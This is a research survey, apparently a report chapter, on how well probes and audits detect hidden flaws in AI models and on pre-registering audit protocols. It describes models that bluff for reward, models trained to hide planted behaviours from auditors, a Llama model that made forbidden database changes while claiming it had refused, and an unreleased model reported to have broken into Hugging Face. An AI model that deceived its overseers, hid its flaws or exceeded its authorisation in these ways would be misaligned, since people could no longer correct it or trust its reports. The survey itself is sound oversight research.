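*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what happens to a probe when training continues after the probe is fitted. The main model had three billion weights and solved logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. Training rewarded the model for answering "derivable" even when it gave no valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only if the model also listed everything that does follow and a checker accepted the list. When the reward for the unchecked answer was too high, the model called every conclusion derivable, which Bottman and Oblomkov describe as bluffing.

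Before this training, they fitted a probe that read the correct answer from the model's activations with 99% accuracy. They then applied the frozen probe to ten models that had ended up bluffing. It still ranked the puzzles well, with scores from 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it classed 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, matching the models' false answers.

The probe classified a puzzle as derivable if its score was above zero. In models that stayed honest, the underivable puzzles averaged between -9 and -18. In the bluffing models, they averaged between +2 and +13, and the derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27. The derivable puzzles still scored higher on average, but training had moved most puzzles in both groups above zero. In one bluffing model, the frozen probe was therefore right only 50.8% of the time, about chance, while a refitted probe was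 right 97.5% of the time.

The original threshold remained 91% to 99.6% accurate in models that stayed honest, but it failed in the models where auditors would have needed it. Testing it on a well-behaved checkpoint would therefore have falsely reassured them.

The kind of threshold recipe described earlier would have worked better. If the auditors had recalculated the threshold on each finished model so that it misclassified only 2% of the derivable puzzles, the threshold would have risen with the scores, and the probe could have caught many of the bluffs. It would still have missed some, because the two groups' scores overlapped in the worst cases.

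The evidence comes from one small model, one family of puzzles and at most 160 steps of training, which directly rewarded the false answer the probe was meant to expose. More varied training might shift the scores less, or it might damage the ranking too. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average ranking score of deception probes outside their original domain fell to 0.376, worse than chance, after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes.

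### Four teams and one hidden objective

These experiments show how a method can fail, but not how often competent auditors would find a problem. Blind tests on models with planted flaws can provide an estimate of that rate.

In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, the three successful teams had the model's weights and training data. They searched the data, tried prompts meant to trick the model into revealing itself, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into separate features. The team that failed could only send the model messages through an API.

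Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the exercise as evidence that access matters, but the exercise can't show how much the weights and the training data each contributed. The data were unusually revealing because the researchers had planted the flaw partly by adding documents that described it, and a flaw that emerged by accident wouldn't come with such documents.

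The number of teams is also very small. If all three teams with full access succeed, the true success rate for such teams could plausibly be as low as 29%. The same people can't repeat the exercise to improve the estimate, because they already know the answer.

### An automated auditor and 56 flawed models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start every audit from scratch. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some were obvious, such as constantly flattering the user, while others appeared only in certain situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

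Each behaviour came in four versions, making 56 models. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and half from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown it. Many then admitted the behaviour when asked, which a model that was really hiding something might not do, so the researchers trained all 56 not to confess. They trained half on examples of answers that gave nothing away, and the rest with a harsher method that also penalised confessions.

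The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It talked to each model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. One correct guess counted as success. It repeated each audit 16 times with each set of tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. These tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques gave no improvement.

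Tools that look inside the model helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the harsher training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One tool, which changed the model's activations to make it more honest, was harmful overall. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

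Success varied widely between flaws, which the averages don't show. Using conversation alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but deference to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Sparse autoencoders helped it find one model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 audits, up from one. With activation oracles, which describe activations in English much like the natural-language autoencoders Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6, it found the bias in 14. But with the best prompting tools, it found the bias in 15 without examining the model's internals.

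Another flaw was that the model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped uncover it. A prompting tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did help, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

The agent sometimes had the evidence and misread it. One model with a planted flaw became more excitable as a conversation went on. Summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent took it for flattery. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out a feature about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

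The detection rate would therefore probably change if either the tool or the reader of its output changed. A protocol that names a tool should also specify the reader, whether a person or a particular AI model, and how much time or text the reader gets. Current models are much stronger than Haiku 4.5, so an audit with one of them might do considerably better, but the auditors would have to measure the new rate instead of reusing the old one.

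### Choosing the controls decides the result

How the researchers planted the flaw mattered even more than which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the flaw from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that had learned the flaw from conversations and had the harsher training. For those models, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

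The earlier worked protocol requires auditors to flag at least eight of ten models with planted flaws. The table shows how often an auditor with the success rates Sheshadri and colleagues measured would do so, if all ten models were equally hard to flag and the results were independent.

| Auditing method and planted-flaw models | Success rate | Chance of finding at least eight of ten |
|---|---|---|
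| Best prompting tool, models from documents with milder training | 86.6% | 86% |
| Best prompting tool, all 56 models | 58.0% | 14% |
| Conversation alone, all 56 models | 35.5% | 0.5% |
| Average of all tools, models from conversations with harsher training | 22.2% | 0.02% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, which had to identify the behaviour, while auditors under the worked protocol only have to raise an alarm. Even so, a developer's choice of how to train the flawed copies could make the same auditor almost certain to fail the controls or likely to pass them. The protocol therefore has to register the training recipe for the planted flaws as carefully as the probe, and include some models trained hard not to confess.

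Auditors also need to tune their tools on one set of models with planted flaws and measure the tools' performance on another. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their models for tool development, but the published rates appear to include those 12. If so, the rates may be slightly too high for new models.

### How much looking inside adds

An interpretability audit is worth doing only if it finds things that questioning the model would miss. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by training 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decided whether to break a safety policy, given ten facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on. The rule used between one and four of these facts.

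A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a confident explanation that named the wrong facts, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI model then saw ten of the decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and tried to work out the rule. A second AI model used its proposed rule to predict the other 90.

When the models gave no explanation, predictions based on the ten decisions alone were 75.0% correct. Two methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer, raised this to 77.9% and 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the other internal tools made no real difference. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them gave 81.8%, better than any internal tool. When the explanations were false, asking gave 73.1%, slightly worse than not asking, while the better gradient method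 reached 78.7%.

These gains are small given full access to a model's weights. A simple program that knew the form of the rules and took a vote among those that fit the ten decisions scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, without looking inside them. Real auditors don't know what form a hidden flaw will take, but the result suggests that a good guess about it can help as much as the best of these tools.

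Zhong and colleagues also looked at why most of the tools failed. The gradient scores depended mainly on whether the rule used a fact, while scores from some of the other tools depended mostly on which fact it was, whether or not the rule used it. Such a tool can show that a model represents the level of oversight without showing that oversight affects its decision. A protocol that treats "no feature about oversight was active" as a clean result would rely on the kind of reading that did worst in this study.

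Zhong and colleagues' main comparison gives the best version of each kind of tool, out of 18 versions in all. Choosing the best versions strengthens the finding that most kinds didn't help, but it may slightly overstate how well the gradient methods work. They then had an AI agent try to improve on those methods. It ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours, for about $600, and gained only one or two percentage points. At that price, a developer could also afford to search a checkpoint for the probe that raises the fewest alarms.

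The benchmark is artificial in ways that could help or hurt the tools. The facts were clearly labelled, the rules were simple, and the AI models couldn't ask follow-up questions. Results on a model with two billion weights may also be weak evidence about much larger models.

Goyal and colleagues found more value in access to a model's internals for one task that matters to outside auditors. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and found that this access was decisive for detecting when a developer had substituted the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer mattered a great deal, while further layers added little. An outside auditor who can't get full access might therefore still do useful work with one layer, provided the protocol specifies which one.

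### From planted flaws to real ones

Auditors need to know a method's false-alarm rate as well as its detection rate. AuditBench can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate because all 56 of its models have a planted flaw. For example, an agent that makes ten guesses about every model would also make ten about a harmless one, and those false alarms would not show up in its AuditBench results.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this is because narrow additional training tends to change a small part of the model in a way that is easy to read. They cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent could infer the subject of such training much better by comparing the model's activations before and after it than by questioning the model.

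Accidental flaws could also be easier to find than planted ones. Researchers trained the AuditBench models not to confess, whereas a model that developed a flaw by accident may admit it to anyone who asks. Nobody knows which planted flaws are most like those that would appear in a commercial model, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of planted-flaw models.

Variety helps only with problems somebody has thought of. Goyal and colleagues cite the benchmark Liars' Bench, on which existing lie detectors consistently failed on some types of lie, especially when the lie could not be identified from the transcript alone. In their own experiments, deeper access to the model did not always help a probe detect types of lie that were missing from its training.

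How much a clean result should raise auditors' confidence that a model is harmless depends heavily on how much better the method detects planted flaws than natural ones. Suppose a method flags 58% of planted-flaw models and 2% of harmless ones, and the auditors put the chance that the model is flawed at 50% before the audit. If the method also flags 58% of models with natural flaws, a clean result raises the probability that the model is harmless from 50% to 70%. If it flags 29% of them, the probability rises only to 58%. The auditors would see the same clean result and the same success with their controls in both cases.

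A protocol can at least stop auditors from treating the planted rate as the real one. The auditors could register a lower rate for the safety argument, such as half the measured rate, and explain the discount. This rate would be a guess, but they would have made it before knowing whether they needed it.

Developers could also use controls that are closer to natural flaws. Jayabahu cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that documented deception in models after reinforcement learning of the kind developers use in production. Developers have old checkpoints and earlier models in which staff later discovered real problems. If the auditors ran their registered method on those models, without knowing which had the problems, they would learn how often it finds flaws that nobody planted. Only a few such models would be available, and they would include only flaws that someone eventually noticed.

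## AI studies that registered their protocols, and how they departed from them

No leading AI developer has published an audit protocol to follow, so the nearest evidence comes from several 2026 studies of AI models. Their authors wrote decision rules in advance and then reported where they had departed from them. The authors chose to disclose these departures, so the cases can show what goes wrong with a protocol but not how often.

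### A proposal from 2023

As a safeguard, machine-learning researchers already trained a model on one set of examples, chose between versions of it on a second, and scored the chosen version once on a third set that they had kept aside. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) argued in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that this leaves many choices open, including what to predict and how to measure success. Their example is a model that predicts how often people will repost a social media post. If it only has to predict whether a post will reach ten reposts, it can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts do. If it has to predict the number of reposts, it explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could report only the first.

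Hofman and colleagues proposed a registration form in two parts. Researchers complete the first part before they train anything, and the second after they have chosen a model but before they score it on the reserved data. The team interviewed machine-learning researchers who had used the form in a practice exercise, and concluded that several might have reported biased scores without it.

Splitting the registration form would also help with an audit, because registering early protects the protocol but makes it harder to write. Auditors could register the claim, the number of alarms that would fail the model, and the consequences of failure months before training ends. They could add the layers, scripts and prompts a few weeks before it ends, when they know more about the model.

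### Who registered what

The study closest to interpretability, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), concerns activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs, for example to make it refuse more requests. It compared the steering strength needed in ordinary chat with that needed when the model works as an agent with tools. As an agent, one Qwen model needed only about 63% of the strength it needed in chat, while a Llama model needed about 21% more. Pinto chose the questions and decided what to claim, and an AI system wrote the registrations, ran the experiments and scored the results.

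Two studies tested behaviour. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models 20 customer-service and IT-support tasks, repeated each task up to 32 times, and compared the database before and after each run to check for damage the model had done. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a model play a text adventure and then declare whether it had completed its quest, which the game's code could check. On four identical games, each played ten times, the model made a definite claim 38 times out of 40 when its only possible answers were "complete" and "unreachable". When Bronder added "incomplete" as an option, the model made a definite claim seven times.

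Amogh Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked whether published claims that a compressed model matches its original are based on enough test items. Joyjeet Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt a published model that predicts a walking robot's movements and tested its estimates of its own errors. The estimates ranked the errors well but were far too small. Similarly, Bottman and Oblomkov's frozen probe kept its ranking, but its threshold failed.

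Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, studied how scoring choices change which of two systems looks better. They found 13 reversals, ten of which involved the same choice about how to set a threshold. The table covers these six studies. A seventh, Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), measured how well one company's AI model finds faults in work by another company's model. Dong registered every study that involved calling a model, and did so before the first call.

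| Study | What the author registered | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto | 47 study designs, with 299 decision rules | The project's own repository | Before each paid run, though some unpaid analyses came after the data |
| Khurdi | Criteria for keeping or dropping three claims | A tagged version of the author's repository | Before any contact with three reserved models |
| Amogh Singh | Rules for auditing 17 claims, and for an experiment | The author's repository, with hashes of key files | By 15 July 2026, 11 days before the experiment's verdict |
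| Bronder | Rules for three series of games | The author's repository | During the first run, 18 seconds before the second, and before the third |
| Joyjeet Singh | A rule for each main comparison | The author's repository | Before the data in all but one case |
| Lu and colleagues | Predictions about when rankings reverse | The authors' own released archive | Before the results, with 147 later amendments to the record |

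### Ambiguous wording

Amogh Singh's registration set the margin, the largest difference in accuracy that still counts as no difference, at two percentage points, and added in brackets "and at the claim's own margin when it states one". In a first pass at two points, one of 12 claims turned out to rest on too few test items.

On rereading the clause, Singh decided that a source reporting a difference of 0.15 points had in effect claimed a margin of 0.15 points. The number of items needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 0.15 points requires about 178 times as many as a margin of two. The count of inadequate claims rose to five, but Singh then removed one because its source had measured the quality of image captions, which the registered method could not score. The published count remained at four for ten days.

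Singh withdrew the reading on 31 July because no source had stated a margin in advance. Singh had mistaken the differences they reported, which were results, for tolerances chosen beforehand. The count went back to one, and the total fell to 11 because a full-text review had also removed a claim that didn't meet the entry rule.

The misreading favoured the paper's argument that such claims lack evidence, although removing the caption claim had the opposite effect. The clause should have required a margin "stated before the results" and specified two points in every other case.

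Khurdi had trouble with the word "pooled" in the second claim, which required a pooled miss rate above 50%. A rate that high would mean that a single test of a model on a task where it sometimes does damage would usually look clean. Five pairs of model and task in the reserved group produced damage. Averaging their miss rates equally gives 57.5%, but weighting each pair by its number of damaging runs gives 49.4%, which fails. A third reading, which Khurdi doesn't discuss, is to count all 112 runs on those pairs together, of which 70, or about 63%, were clean.

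Khurdi reported both of the first two figures and used the equally weighted one as the main result. A formula in the registration would have removed the ambiguity, as would the rehearsal suggested earlier, in which two outsiders apply a draft protocol to invented results. Those results would need to include awkward cases, such as sources with no stated margin and pairs with very different damage rates, because the different readings give the same answer in easy cases.

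### Broken instruments

Pinto checked whether the analysis code could report every outcome that the registered rules allowed. In one finished study, the code couldn't report any outcome for two of the rules. Pinto added the missing code, and both results matched the registered predictions. Pinto doesn't count them as blind tests because he or she had seen the data by then.

An audit script could have a similar fault if it can report "pass" and "inconclusive" but not "fail", even when the scores meet the written rule for failing a model. Before registering the script, the auditors could run it on three invented sets of scores, one for each outcome, and confirm that it reports all three.

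The first version of Pinto's checker was also faulty. It matched outcome names so loosely that it reported no defects, although 40 outcomes lacked code at the time. Another check read the wrong file. Pinto's system had planted an error to test that check, but the error was in the same wrong file, so the check passed the test. A later review found the mistake.

Pinto registered a rule that admitted a model only if steering changed its behaviour by at least 25 percentage points and did better than random directions of the same size. The code tested only the first condition. Testing the second would have excluded one combination of model and behaviour, but the main result did not depend on it.

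The omission was larger in Amogh Singh's study. The code should have tried earlier runs when two models' newest runs used different prompts, as the protocol specified, but it skipped the comparison instead. This error and a fault in reading some files left out 553 comparisons that the corrected code could analyse. The loss wasn't random, because it affected models that had been retested.

Singh found both faults by rebuilding ten comparisons from the protocol's text. All 262 numbers checked were correct, but whole groups of comparisons were missing. Rerunning the original code would have confirmed the numbers without revealing the missing groups. For an audit, this suggests asking a second person to write the analysis from the protocol alone and running both versions on a checkpoint.

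Under Khurdi's registration, any group of runs was invalid and had to be rerun if more than 20% ended in errors. Two groups in the main analysis exceeded this limit, one with nine errors in 16 runs and the other with six. Khurdi kept both. In the first, all nine failed runs had altered the database before failing, so they counted as damage. Dropping that group would have raised the miss rate from 57.5% to 62.5%, which would have helped the paper's argument. Keeping it was therefore the cautious choice for that figure, but Khurdi made that choice after seeing the results.

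Pinto's project had a stricter safeguard than Khurdi's. One experiment compared two ways of running an agent and required both to cover exactly the same test items. After 14,800 runs, one side had 199 items and the other had 200, so Pinto scored none of the main questions. That is a lot to lose over one missing item, and the registration could have allowed an analysis of the items both sides shared. But the safeguard was part of the procedure that produced the results, so a missing item stopped the procedure, whereas Khurdi's safeguard depended on the author deciding to rerun the tests.

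Test material can be faulty too. Dong needed faultless reports and datasets to measure the auditor's false alarms, but on reading the flags, Dong found that some pointed to real defects accidentally introduced while preparing the material. The threshold recipe described earlier has the same weakness. Suppose that 20 of its 1,000 harmless texts actually contain lies and get the highest scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile would fall in the middle of those 20, so the probe would miss about half of all similar lies. Auditors should therefore read the highest-scoring harmless texts on a checkpoint and correct the list before registering it.

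### Late registration

Bronder drafted the rules for the first series of games on 8 July 2026, while the games were running but before reading any of them. For the second series, Bronder saved a dated version of the rules in the repository 18 seconds before launching the run of 160 games. But Bronder had just finished a small trial of the same set-up, and launched the full run because the trial had gone well.

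In a final audit, readers would learn more from the list of pilot runs that the protocol already calls for than from the length of the gap. Amogh Singh disclosed that five of the 17 claims and the results of two pilot comparisons were known before registration. Singh then left all 99 comparisons involving the two pilot pairs out of the headline figures.

Bronder's logs also record which version of the files each run used and whether those files had uncommitted changes. The log for a side experiment shows that they did. Bronder thinks the changes were probably to a script for reading the results, but readers can't check this. Still, the logs connect the rules to the run, which PRML, the timestamping tool described earlier, can't yet do.

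Joyjeet Singh committed one rule 2.9 hours after its runs had finished, and withdrew that rule's pre-registered status. The paper gives the lead time for every rule, so readers can judge each one separately.

Software could prevent most of these problems. The program that starts an audit could block the run if the protocol has no outside timestamp or if anyone has changed the files since the last commit. However, this check would not prevent undisclosed trial runs.

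### Changes of mind

Some protocol changes come early enough to do no harm. A review of the first version of Khurdi's plan exposed five loopholes, and Khurdi closed them before running any reserved model. The first version let the results from a single model settle the first claim. It also let two results from one model count as confirmation across models, set no minimum number of damage-producing pairs for the miss rate, and allowed extra runs if the early results looked uncertain. Finally, it counted models that never did damage as confirming the claim that no task causes damage every time. The second version counted that claim as tested only if the reserved models did damage at least eight times, and they did so 42 times. Planted-flaw models serve the same purpose as that minimum in an interpretability audit.

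Khurdi also specified that if anyone fixed the test code after a reserved model had run, that model would lose its reserved status and the test would have to start again on a new one. A final audit has only one finished model, so the auditors can't replace it. They could instead reserve a second set of prompts and use it only if they have to repair something after the first set has run.

In 12 of 16 runs, a Llama model made a forbidden change while announcing that it had refused, and Khurdi expected other models to do the same. The registered test required at least one of two large reserved models to do this in four or more of 16 runs, and more often than it did any other kind of damage. One model did it in none of its 12 damaging runs, and the other did it in one of its four. Khurdi therefore dropped the general claim and reported the behaviour as specific to one family of models.

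Pinto stopped work twice under registered rules and writes of having "preferred not to" see either rule take effect. The first rule stopped an experiment, expected to cost about $205, on whether changing the format of an agent's instructions changes the steering strength it needs. The experiment could go ahead only if a free preliminary check showed that the measurements could rank the formats, and the check failed in all six combinations of model family and measurement. Using only the earliest measurement would have let part of the experiment go ahead on two families, but Pinto rejected this because the choice would have depended on knowing which measurement passed.

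The second rule concerned Pinto's own formula for predicting the change in steering strength. The registration required stopping if an existing published measure also predicted the change, and one did. Pinto had also registered a prediction for a new model, Gemma, after the measure behind the formula had ranked four and then five earlier model families perfectly. The formula predicted that Gemma would need more strength as an agent than in chat, but it needed less, about 62% of the chat figure.

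These cases are encouraging, but the researchers had little to lose by stopping. A researcher who publishes a failed prediction loses a claim and probably gains some credibility, whereas a developer that stops a release loses revenue.

A long series of amendments is harder to judge. Lu and colleagues logged 147, each with a timestamp and a one-line summary, and kept their failed predictions in the paper. One of their main results is that their new way of combining scores performs as well as the best single scoring method, within a margin of 0.10. They chose that margin after fixing the plan, but labelled the result exploratory. To find out whether any amendment made a favourable result easier to reach, a reader would have to go through all 147.

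An audit log should mark any change that made passing easier and was made after the auditors had seen the finished model's scores, because those are the changes readers mainly need to find. The audit report should also give the result under the old rule, as Amogh Singh's data files do for the withdrawn margin.

Another option is to register the new idea as a separate test. In Dong's study of scientific code, the auditor flagged 68.7% of correct programs, partly on the grounds that one step didn't solve the whole problem. Dong then registered a second test with a clearer description of the task. The share of correct programs flagged fell to 36.0%, but the share of faulty programs caught also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%. Dong reported both tests.

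### Registries that the authors keep themselves

The six studies in the table relied mainly on records that their authors controlled. The commit dates come from the authors' own computers, and the owner of a Git repository can set the dates and rewrite the history before publishing it. Bronder replies that a forger would have to fabricate logs of runs that lasted for hours and produced millions of words. But without forging anything, an author could run a test, dislike the result, delete the log, change the rules and run it again. Bronder plans to use an outside registry and cryptographic timestamps for the next series.

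The authors also judged their own departures from protocol. Seven passages in Amogh Singh's registration needed interpreting, and Singh, who worked alone, interpreted all of them. Singh often chose readings that went against the paper's interest, but a developer's staff auditing its own model would have more reason to read an unclear passage in the model's favour.

Keeping their own records had some benefits for the teams. Pinto's rules and code were in one place, so a program could compare them, which would be difficult with a form on a public registry. But it often took a fresh reader to expose a mistake. Before Bronder's third series, the lead analyst had concluded from part of the transcripts that the control condition was clean. A separate AI session with no memory of the earlier work read all of them and found that it wasn't, and the team repaired its detection software before the launch.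 Dong had a model from another company check every report against the raw records, over three to 21 rounds, and published the reviews.

For an audit of a commercial model, these reviewers would need to see what the developer discarded as well as what it kept. The developer could automatically send every commit and run log to an outside assessor as staff create them. The assessor would then have the abandoned protocols and failed runs, and could count the attempts before the one that passed.

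## How AI developers and outside evaluators set their criteria now

AI developers already set some criteria before a model is finished. Most are capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would lead a developer to treat a model as dangerous. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which they can revise. An interpretability audit instead examines a model's aims and honesty. Developers and outside evaluators have begun to agree on which claims about these to test, but they have published very little about what result would count as a failure.

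### How often readers can see the rule

The developer of PRML, the timestamping tool described earlier, has published two figures on how often evaluators disclose their rules. PRML is meant to fix a lack of disclosure, so its developer has an interest in the figures being low. One figure comes from Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues have applied to 635 benchmarks. According to the developer's Manifund page, the cards' preregistration field is filled in for 0.0% of them.

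That may make the gap look worse than it is. Reuel and colleagues compile the cards from published sources, so the field would stay blank if someone registered a plan elsewhere and never linked to it. But much else is missing too, and the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation that the cards have room for. Reuel and colleagues also compared pairs of reports, one from a model's developer and one from an outsider. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and the developers supplied 0.0%. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with.

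The other figure concerns Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for testing companies' AI applications. It asks participants, in writing, to publish their pass thresholds. PRML's developer read all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and could work out the decision rule in three of them. Only one gave a number, 80%, which is a benchmark from US employment regulators that auditors use to look for bias in hiring.

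One person made this count, and another reader might find the rule in a few more cases. Some participants may also have set a threshold in advance without publishing it. Still, a written request clearly wasn't enough to get most of them to publish one, and medical journals had much the same experience with their registration rule.

### Thresholds that developers can rewrite

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In May 2026, the company described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Less than three months later, it announced that it was rewriting the framework.

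*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports two events behind OpenAI's decision to rewrite its safety framework. OpenAI had found that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity, and had paused work on it. During testing, one of the company's unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

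At the same time, OpenAI tightened one rule to require activation classifiers, a kind of probe, during all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The classifiers check every token, or fragment of text, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. They add about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

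OpenAI therefore requires an interpretability method during training and use, but not at a final audit. The protocol for a later audit would have to list these classifiers among the measures OpenAI used in training.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the critical threshold, a level it had never assigned to a model before. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

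The old threshold clearly had some effect, since OpenAI stopped work when a model came close to it and later accepted that the model had crossed it. But the company was revising its rules for dangerous models when it already had one it wanted to release. We can't tell from the dates whether a change made in those weeks was a sensible update or a convenient one. It would help if OpenAI stated what the old framework would have required for Astra alongside what the new one requires. An audit log should include the same comparison for any rule changed after the scores are in.

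In late September, OpenAI also scrapped the release of a new Astra model because of its behaviour, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This counts against the assumption that a developer will always find a way to pass its own model. But an outsider can't tell from that statement where the bar was, or whether OpenAI set it before seeing how the model behaved.

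In February 2026, Anthropic issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it could show beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. TIME reported the company's view that stopping unilaterally would achieve little while competitors carried on. That may be right, but the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

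The policy also has a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic can treat it as met based on a forecast. In November, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. This was the less convenient conclusion for Anthropic, but outsiders can't check a company's expectations, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have forecast slower progress.

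Both companies' thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. OpenAI's September guidelines are closer to the subject of an alignment audit. They call for safety documentation before a frontier training run continues, with the aim of producing a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough. A developer that followed the guidelines would have to judge a model at least once before it was finished, so an audit protocol might need more than one decision date.

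### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Ten days later, OpenAI named four areas that it wanted them to test and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix what evaluators find before they publish. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

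| Assessor | What the parties fixed in advance | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming | Four claims, two stages, four months, two public reports | How many models, checkpoints and records Apollo would see |
| METR | The training run to examine, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR's priorities, searches and experiments within that run |
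| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The subject (OpenAI's own alignment tests after training) and a length of six weeks | Any further access, which Transluce can request and OpenAI can refuse |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | General aims, such as monitoring and debugging training runs | Which claim, if any, its analysis would support or refute |

Apollo's part is the closest to a registered study. It concerns subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that developers use to align or control it or its successors. On 1 October, six weeks before the pilot became public, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to build frontier models. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests suggest the model has no tendency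 towards it, that the model never attempted it inside the company, and that overseers would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims were therefore dated and public before Apollo's team started work. Apollo had already proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such assessments be built around developers' safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or refute. OpenAI has written that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the set-up was designed to test.

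But two of the claims had changed slightly by November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newer wording. In October, the second claim was that tests suggest the model "does not have a propensity for subversion". In November, it was that tests "do not elicit subversion", which would also be true of a subversive model that recognised the tests and behaved well. The fourth claim changed from reasoning that "would be detected" to reasoning that "would be detectable". Detectable reasoning can still go undetected if nobody has switched on a monitor, and OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face.

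There is no sign that anyone meant to weaken the claims, and the newer wording of the second is arguably more accurate about what a test can show. But Apollo could reach different verdicts on the two versions from the same evidence. A registered protocol would specify which version Apollo has to assess in its reports.

Goodfire's part is the most relevant to an interpretability audit, but it is also the part the parties specified least. Goodfire's researchers will use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

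The arrangement makes sense for improving the model but is less useful for an audit. If OpenAI's researchers change the model in response to what Goodfire finds, a later clean result from the same tools will be weaker evidence.

Transluce published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can't accept payment from OpenAI for the work. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report every request, OpenAI's answer, and how any refusal affected the conclusions. This is similar to the log of deviations that a protocol needs, but it covers changes in access rather than method.

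However, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Every model is internal until its release, so an auditor under this rule couldn't publish a final audit until the developer released the model. If the audit led the developer to scrap the model, the public might never learn the result. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone other than the managers who launch models will see them.

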